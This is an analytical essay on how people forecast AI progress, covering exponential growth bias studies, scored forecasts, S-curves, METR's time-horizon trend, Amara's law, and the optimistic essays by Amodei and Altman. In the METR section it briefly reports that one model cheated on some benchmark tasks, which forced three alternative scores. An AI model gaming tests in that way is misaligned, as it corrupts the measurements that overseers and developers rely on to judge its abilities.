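Study 6 tested the two biases together. Meikle told 909 people that computers would soon either help humans or replace them in 50,000 of the 125 million US jobs, and that this number would rise each year by 50,000, 10% or 50%. They then rated how much they agreed that computers would be helping or replacing humans in essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the rate. People agreed more when computers were helping (4.09) than replacing (3.48), and more at the slowest rate (3.99) than at the fastest (3.63).

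Meikle counts the second difference as support for his hypothesis, but anyone unsure whether machines can do every job should think it more likely to happen within 2,500 years than within 37. The date for the fastest rate also doesn't follow from the figures, since 50,000 growing by 50% a year passes 125 million in 2038. The study did not find a special resistance to fast growth with bad consequences (p = 0.28), a result that would have linked the biases. Meikle suggests the sample may have been too small.

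Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) reports two experiments on the subject. According to the University of Kansas announcement, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, participants resisted unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. An error in the announcement also illustrates how hard large exponents are to handle. It gives the result of doubling a penny 64 times as more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

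### Forecasts scored against outcomes

Forecasts with dates and numbers avoid some of these problems because they can be checked against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

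| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
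| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| When AI will solve a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were above average for the people surveyed, so the typical forecaster did worse still.

Todd made his formal forecasts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* explains that most of its superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 58 superforecasters, 1,022 members of the public and 277 experts. Of those experts, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, so many of the "AI experts" don't build AI.

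An older tournament supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores predictions that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in 2022. Four of the questions concerned AI's results on three tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

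An event given a 10% chance can happen without proving the forecaster wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence against the forecaster, but weaker than the same number of independent misses would be. If AI in general improves faster than expected, nearly every AI forecast will be too low.

Todd's timing also favours finding underestimates. He wrote in October 2026, before many of the forecasts were due. A year-end forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. For example, Todd thought his own revenue forecast of $225 billion might prove too optimistic, but it was too early to check. The timing can't explain misses as large as 32% against 94%, though it may make the overall record look more one-sided than it is.

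Some forecasters did expect faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario, which has AI taking over most AI research during 2027. They found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion.

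Company leaders' forecasts look much less accurate if a late arrival counts as a miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of prominent predictions, had settled five by September and marked four as wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence about company leaders in general. The result also depends heavily on the scoring, because a hit-or-miss list counts an event that comes a year late as a failure, while Todd's comparison counts it as a near success.

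### Miscalculating a trend and doubting it

Todd gives two main reasons for his low forecasts, and only the first is exponential growth bias. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%, which is linearizing. The second reason is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, and he often chose a number halfway between the two. Someone without exponential growth bias could have done the same. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

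Another survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, shows a large underestimate with little sign of exponential growth bias. It covers 421 people, most of whom expected AI to surpass human workers soon. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. When forecasters explained their reasoning, many said they had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. It grew about 4.8 times, from a starting point higher than the figure the survey gave them. They were right to multiply but used too small a number, and a one-year forecast involves no compounding of a yearly rate that they could have neglected.

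The same group did well on AI tests. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated one programming test, at 88% against 81%, and underestimated a cybersecurity test, at 62% against 82%. Epoch AI suspects that some of those who underestimated the cybersecurity score had ignored the existing trend and argued only that the test was hard. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would attract attention. A lesson in exponential growth would not have changed this second view, which was about how companies behave.

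Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. People who underestimated growth in every field would be unlikely to make that mistake, so their low forecasts for AI probably partly reflected their beliefs about AI.

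*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) explains those beliefs differently. Erdil argues that forecasters often imagine AI doing its current tasks better and more cheaply, without allowing for tasks it can't do yet. His example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the fifth of work, by wages, that language models could affect, takes the 23% of it that would be worth automating, and assumes a modest cost saving on that share. Erdil finds the result reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model. The calculation doesn't involve a growth rate, and Erdil thinks its mistake is holding the list of tasks fixed for a decade.

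This account fits Schrittwieser's own examples better than exponential growth bias does. A person who concludes from today's mistakes that AI will never program well has assumed no growth, rather than underestimated its rate. A person who sees no difference between two models has misjudged the recent trend, perhaps because her everyday questions were too easy to show it. Schrittwieser may be right that both are wrong, but explaining exponential growth to them would probably not help.

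His comparison with COVID-19 has limits too. Extending the curve in February 2020 gave the right warning for the next few weeks, but every epidemic eventually slows. Whether AI in 2025 still had much growth ahead or was about to slow depended on facts about AI that the shape of past growth could not show.

The best evidence for Schrittwieser's view is that doubting the trend has led to bad forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that extended the current trend beat individual forecasters, though partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Doubts about what tests measure have also sometimes been wrong. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027, partly because he thought solving problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas. The distinction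 was sensible, but by Todd's account AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Repeated surveys could help distinguish doubt that a trend will last from miscalculation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel again answered a question from its first survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Someone who doubted that a trend would last has reason to raise her forecast each time the trend continues. If her forecasts stay too low by the same proportion year after year, and she says she expects the trend to continue, miscalculation becomes the more likely explanation.

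Doubts about whether tests predict practical effects have proved more justified. Epoch AI points out that a forecaster can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because real work is messier than test tasks. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Epoch AI's forecasters overestimated the public's reaction. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%, but the figure reached only about 0.6%.

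## Does talk of exponential AI progress itself mislead?

Calling AI progress exponential describes its past, but many listeners take it as a forecast. If growth is about to slow, a person who extends the curve will overestimate future progress. This is the opposite of the mistake people made in the laboratory experiments, and the error can be just as large. The risk depends on how far growth is from its limit, and the early part of a growth curve gives almost no information about that.

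### The logistic curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to how much of the available room has gone. If *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate at the very start, a quantity *y* grows at the rate *r*(1 − *y*/*K*). At 1% of the ceiling it still grows at 99% of the original rate, and at half the ceiling it grows at half that rate. Starting from *y*₀, the amount after time *t* is

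*y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *y*₀) / *y*₀) × e^(−*rt*)).

Suppose the quantity starts at 1. The table gives time in doubling times, meaning the time the quantity would take to double without a ceiling.

| Doubling times | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
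| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five doubling times the two S-curves differ by only 3%, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher. As with the 1975 number series, ordinary measurement error could hide a gap that small. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to AI progress, because small changes in data from only the left side of the curve produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

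The slowdown also becomes noticeable late. Going from a sixteenth of the ceiling to an eighth takes only 10% longer than each of the first doublings did. The next doubling takes 22% longer than those first ones, and the last, which ends at half the ceiling, takes 58% longer. If the early doublings took four months each, the last two would take about eleven months together, so observers might get less than a year's warning.

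In February 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's trend was an S-curve about to flatten. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and says these effectively debunked the paper by staying on the exponential trend. The new models were evidence against an immediate plateau, but they would also have stayed on trend if the ceiling were higher than the researchers thought, as the last column of the table shows.

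### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Even if one technology levels off, another may replace it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil built a theory of history on this idea. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that every new one builds on the last and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential.

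Technologies that each level off can together produce exponential growth if new ones arrive at regular intervals and each improves on the last by the same factor. In a long series where a new technology takes over every five years and levels off ten times higher than the one before, the total grows tenfold every five years. That is 58% a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. Growth slows if the gaps between technologies lengthen or each one brings a smaller proportional improvement than the last.

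Kurzweil's model for this was computer chips. Engineers built calculating machines from electrical relays, then vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Even within that period, one source of improvement replaced another. When processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and AI developers later turned to graphics chips, which do many calculations at once.

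One objection is that when progress in one technology flattens, another won't necessarily take over. Moore's law slipped, and in 2015 Intel's chief executive put the doubling time closer to two and a half years than two. Another objection is that people choose their examples with hindsight. Computing had a successor each time, but passenger aircraft went from propellers to jets and then stayed at roughly the same speed for more than sixty years, apart from Concorde. In 1960, a person would have had as good a reason to expect further successors in aircraft as in computing.

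Fisher and Severini also give an early example of extrapolation going too far. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. World coal output grew far more slowly after 1913. Kurzweil extends his own law back to the formation of the universe, and some critics accuse him of making a religious argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious. He considers it probable, but not certain, that current trends will continue and that AI far beyond human ability is feasible.

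### METR's trend in 2026

The best-known exponential trend in AI is the growth of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task models can complete. METR fits a curve to a model's chance of success as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. This single figure doesn't show how widely a model's results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks near that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

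| Month in 2026 | Model | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| January | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11, about 71 or over 270 hours |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week, on new tasks |

In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. It also gives three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The lowest counts the attempts where it cheated as failures, the middle one excludes them, and the highest counts them as successes. METR considered none of the three robust.

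The same shortage of hard tasks affected METR's June test of Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, relying partly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That roughly matches the rise from five hours to a forty-hour week in ten months, which is three doublings, or one about every 3.3 months. However, the two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

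The doubling time has shrunk, so task length has been growing faster than exponentially. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The November figure is about 110 days. But most of the acceleration seems to have come before 2026. In *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, task length was already growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months, about the same as the November figure.

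### Arguments for extending the trend

METR finds that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does, and sees no sign of slowing. It has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though the absolute task lengths differ greatly.

Reanalysis also supports the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. This is because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's time horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. The rate would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler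 couldn't check whether it did.

AI might also speed up its own development, which would make the curve steeper. The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration in benchmark progress but cites no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge this claim because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

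### Arguments against extending it

Some of the recent speed may come from a change that companies can make only once. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. When this takes up 1% of a company's computing budget, the company can increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once it takes up half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The analysis therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown, but the predicted period has another year to run.

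Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would appear to progress unusually fast between two and thirty minutes. This could distort the trend for short tasks, but it doesn't explain why growth stayed fast once models had passed thirty minutes.

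The most serious objection concerns the kind of work METR tests. Its standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unclear goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with records of AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the lengths as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam converted the METR-based estimates from a more general index of AI capability. This adds some uncertainty, but not enough to explain the gap.

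An 80% standard is very demanding for messy work, however. If 15% of the jobs that employees hand over can't be done as described, AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. When the required success rate is lower, OpenAI's records show fast improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, perform on research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that the agents finished without human help.

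| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could handle at the March success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. The comparison is rough, because employees may have changed what they asked the agents to do. Naam finds much slower growth than the forecasts implied, using the 80% standard from June to October. His evidence that agents' performance on real work lags far behind their performance on tests is therefore stronger than his evidence that it is improving slowly.

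The lag may be greatest on open-ended tasks like METR's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good. Models are still improving on these tasks. According to Faisal, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 borderline above it.

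Forecasters can reasonably expect a few more doublings in the length of software tasks AI can complete, when the answers can be checked. METR has too few measurements of work that depends on judgement to fit any curve, so applying the software trend to that work is guesswork.

### Tests with a maximum score

Scores on a test marked out of 100% must eventually level off, however much the models improve. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments function, frontier models went from under 1% in March 2026 to over 70% on the standard setup by November, which leaves them less than 30 points to gain.

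The flattening near the top is easier to interpret in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. If a model's odds double every month, its score rises from 70% to 82%, then 90%, then 95%. The monthly gains shrink from twelve points to eight to five, although by this measure the model is improving as steadily as before. A person who sees only the scores may conclude that AI has plateaued when the test is running out of questions the model can't answer.

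METR's time horizon has no maximum in hours, but the tasks used to estimate it only go up to a certain length. Once models could do nearly all of those tasks, the estimates became very uncertain instead of levelling off. Researchers make harder tests when scores level off or estimates become too uncertain, so the long record of AI progress is partly a series of S-curves joined together. The shape of that record depends on how researchers chose each new test as well as on the models' abilities.

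### Amara's law

Amara's law holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that it is unclear when Amara first said it and that colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s.

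The earliest documented version is in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) by the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, which Futility Closet also quotes. Licklider contrasted what people can do in one year with what they can do in five or ten. He called the idea "a modern maxim", so he was probably repeating an existing saying. WIST (2023) records a 1996 version by Bill Gates that contrasts two years with ten.

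Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the pattern to two errors. Excited people forget the mundane obstacles that delay a new technology, and they overlook how its consequences compound. Exponential growth bias could account for the second error but not the first, since a person who neglects compounding guesses too low from the beginning. To make both errors, the person must also start out too enthusiastic, expecting steady gains so large that actual compounding growth takes years to overtake them.

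Amara's law, as usually stated, isn't testable. It doesn't define the short run, the long run or the effect, so a defender can always say that the long run hasn't arrived. To test it, researchers would have to collect forecasts that the same people made for several dates, decide in advance how to measure the effect, and check whether the forecasts were too high for the earlier dates and too low for the later ones. They would also have to include technologies that failed, which people tend to leave out when they recall examples.

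Online shopping is a fairly good example of people overestimating a technology's short-term effects and underestimating its long-term ones. Investors put a lot of money into companies such as Webvan, an American online grocer that went bankrupt in 2001, and two decades later ordering groceries online was routine. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. But Webvan's investors made the first error and Krugman made the second, so even this example doesn't show anyone making both.

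Supersonic passenger travel does not fit the law. In the 1960s many people in aviation expected it to become normal, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service, the last stopped flying in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced them. People overestimated its effect in the short run and, so far, in the long run too. AI has departed from the law in another way, since most of the recent short-run forecasts of its abilities were too low.

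### From capability to effects

Exponential growth in AI capability doesn't imply exponential effects on society. Suppose each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete lets a company automate another 2% of its work. Capability would then grow exponentially while the automated share grew linearly, and delays in diffusion could slow that growth further. The effects could also be abrupt. If a job has ten steps and AI can do nine, the company still needs the employee, but it may stop needing her soon after AI learns the tenth. A writer who imagines steady social change alongside exponential AI progress is therefore making an assumption about how capability affects society, which may be wrong but isn't an arithmetic error.

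A growth curve that levels off may do so far above where it is now. If models can now do tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that length doubles five more times before growth stops, they will be able to do tasks that take 1,280 hours, more than seven months of full-time work.

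## How do optimistic essays about AI pace politics and culture?

The best-known optimistic accounts of a future with very advanced AI are *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. Both think science could move many times faster than it does now, but both describe a society that readers would largely recognise. Amodei explains at length why some things would change more slowly than others, which Altman mostly takes for granted.

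### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei starts by imagining a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can carry out tasks lasting weeks on its own. He argues that such a country would not transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little because data or social resistance already limits progress.

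Amodei looks for an answer in between by borrowing the concept of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests applying this concept to intelligence by asking how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit the benefit.

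- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, making it a thousand times smaller at the start buys only ten more days of useful forecasts.
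- Constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks these have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

He expects most of these limits to loosen and treats only the physical laws as absolute. AI might have to wait for animal experiments at first, then find a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish. It might also help reform clinical trials or set up new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

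Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make them, and often later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing.

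In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. More brilliant researchers can run more experiments side by side, but they can't make the first round finish sooner.

### A fast route to familiar politics

Amodei is less confident about the economy, which depends heavily on people and is intrinsically complex. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which would multiply their output about sixfold in a decade. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, but he gives no precedent for 20%.

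He doubts that AI could plan a whole economy, and he thinks governments won't and shouldn't hand economic policy to a system that could. Yet half of his dream scenario relies on governments adopting what he calls "AI finance ministers and central bankers". He doesn't explain how much authority these would have, so it is unclear how much of economic policy humans would still control.

Amodei does not see AI as inherently favouring democracy, because it can help with propaganda and surveillance as easily as with dissent. He proposes that democratic countries get ahead in AI and share the benefits with countries that join them. If they succeed, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. AI would assist judges without replacing them and help citizens claim benefits they are entitled to.

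Amodei includes "a renaissance of liberal democracy" among the things that could happen in 5 to 10 years. That would be fast political change, and it seems slow beside the medical advances he describes only because the outcome is familiar. Doctors would have cures that nobody has today, while governments would be better-run versions of the ones that Western countries had in 1991.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei expects most people to keep working at first. If AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and get much more done. Even after AI does everything better, comparative advantage could protect workers for a while, since it can still make sense to give them tasks when AI has more valuable things to do. He expects this protection to end eventually, though he doesn't say when, and thinks the economy will then need a new form, perhaps including a universal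 basic income.

Amodei also leaves many social effects of his medical forecasts unexplored. He thinks the human lifespan could double to 150 and discusses what that would do for America's public pensions and health insurance, but not for marriage, careers or inheritance. Some of these effects would take decades because people would first have to live the extra years, but others could begin immediately. For example, a healthy 60-year-old who learns that she may live another 90 years has good reason to reconsider her plans to retire.

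Altman's essay is much shorter and has no comparable framework. He suggests that AI might allow "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", and that robots might build more robots. By 2035, he writes, people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. But he says the 2030s may not be wildly different "in the most important ways", because people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He thinks a new social contract (what citizens and the state owe one another) probably won't arrive all at once, but that gradual changes will have added up to something big when people look back "in a few decades".

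| Domain | Amodei: pace | Amodei: reason | Altman: pace | Altman: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 | Many more discoveries, but experiments take time | No date for cures; research may go 10 to 120 times faster | AI speeds up research, including research on AI |
| Economy | Perhaps 20% growth a year in poor countries | Better decisions and new technology, held back by human constraints | Much richer "so quickly"; no rate given | Automated robots, factories and data centres |
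| Government | Democratic revival possible in 5–10 years | Democracies lead in AI; information flows freely | New social contract emerges over a few decades | None for the slow pace |
| Work | Most people employed at first; new system in the long run | People do what AI can't, then rely on comparative advantage | Whole classes of jobs go, but people adapt quickly | Job change after the industrial revolution |
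| Family and culture | No timetable; relationships still give life meaning | People enjoy things they aren't the best at | Family life, games and swimming continue in the 2030s | People care about other people more than about machines |

### Slowness that is argued for and slowness that is assumed

Writers argue for a slow pace when they name a step that takes time and explain why AI can't shorten it, but they only assume one when they name no such step. An assumed pace may still be right, but readers can't work out what would make it wrong.

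Amodei gives reasons for the limits he describes on biology, while Altman assumes that the social contract will change gradually. Some of Amodei's other claims are only partly supported. Corruption and weak institutions are good reasons to doubt that poor countries will reach 20% growth, but they don't show how long reform would take. On work, he writes that questions about how society is organised tend to resolve themselves "only over time", but he doesn't explain why they are slow to resolve.

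In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expects daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. It points out that not much changed when computers became able to hold a convincing conversation. That is evidence of inertia, though from a much weaker technology than the one under discussion. OpenAI also allows that superintelligence could spread at a speed humanity has never seen.

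Among the claims Amodei argues for, his account of clinical trials is a good one to test because it involves both biology and regulation. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, a drug that raises recovery to 55%, researchers need nearly 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug raises recovery to 90%, they need about 20.

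But a smaller trial isn't always much shorter. If researchers give healthy 60-year-olds a drug to prevent dementia, they have to wait years for enough people in the untreated group to fall ill, however well the drug works. COVID vaccines, which Amodei notes won approval in nine months, could be tested faster because infections appear quickly. His estimate of about a year per drug is therefore plausible for infections but much less so for ageing. He partly concedes this when he writes that people might double the human lifespan within the decade without knowing it yet. He hopes for reliable biological markers that would show early whether an ageing treatment works.

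Altman gives no mechanism for his claim about the social contract, but it can be compared with his claim about research. If researchers did a decade's work every year, thirty years of gradual political change would coincide with 300 years of research at the old pace, or 3,600 years if they did a decade's work every month. These figures overstate what he predicts, since his sentence is conditional and mainly about research on AI. Discoveries might also go unused for a long time. But for politics to remain gradual, something has to keep most of that research from affecting people's lives, and Altman doesn't say what it is.

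Amodei's evidence that people adapt quickly is the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, but that example better supports the claim that they adapt eventually. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, while only a few percent do now. A shift that slow can happen largely through farmers' children choosing other work, but if it took ten years, the farmers themselves would have to retrain.

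Altman also writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve. He is right about the mathematics, and this helps explain why each stage can feel normal to people who have just got used to the last one. But a smooth curve can still rise too fast to keep up with. If a technology doubles in power every year and a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the technology will be four times as powerful at the final vote as it was at the first draft.

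### Critics of the gentle singularity

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman's essay sets a "low bar" for saying a decade is not wildly different. People in 1000 BCE already loved their families and swam in lakes, and people in 100,000 BCE plausibly did too. By that standard, even cities and electricity made no important difference. Altman does write that the 2030s will be wildly different in other ways. But his examples of what will last don't show whether parliaments, property or marriage will.

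Mowshowitz also disputes that people can adapt to almost anything, arguing that nobody can adapt to competing with something far more capable. In chess, people working with computers could beat computers alone for a while, until the people no longer added anything. This is a serious problem for Altman's optimism about jobs, but less of one for his view of culture, since people still want to watch two humans play chess without help, as Mowshowitz himself points out.

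Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that Altman has no model of the world he describes. He can't see how robots by 2028 and superintelligence by 2035 fit with people mostly doing what they usually do. He calls both Altman's and Amodei's essays "basically wish fulfillment". That description is less fair to Amodei, who explains why some fields would move faster than others. But it partly fits Amodei's discussion of work, which suggests several new economic systems and admits that nobody has yet envisioned the right one well.

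Even commentators who favour rapid growth have noticed how reassuring Altman sounds. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats his essay as serious but also as an attempt to persuade, starting with a title that makes superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. Altman's interest in calming the public makes the essay weaker evidence of what he privately expected, though it doesn't make his forecast wrong.

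### Reasons to keep society familiar

Amodei says he avoids a science-fiction tone. He thinks that uploaded minds, space travel and "cyberpunk vibes" make people take claims about AI less seriously, and bring in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. A writer who avoids this tone may leave out strange social changes that he thinks quite likely. But Amodei sets mind uploading aside partly because he expects it to take longer than 5 to 10 years.

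Amodei expects most limits to loosen over time, which implies that institutions will hold AI back most in the first 5 to 10 years. Courts and governments could therefore stay familiar in that decade and become very unfamiliar in the next. He also writes in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". This is a reason to hope that change goes no faster, but it isn't evidence about how fast change will be.

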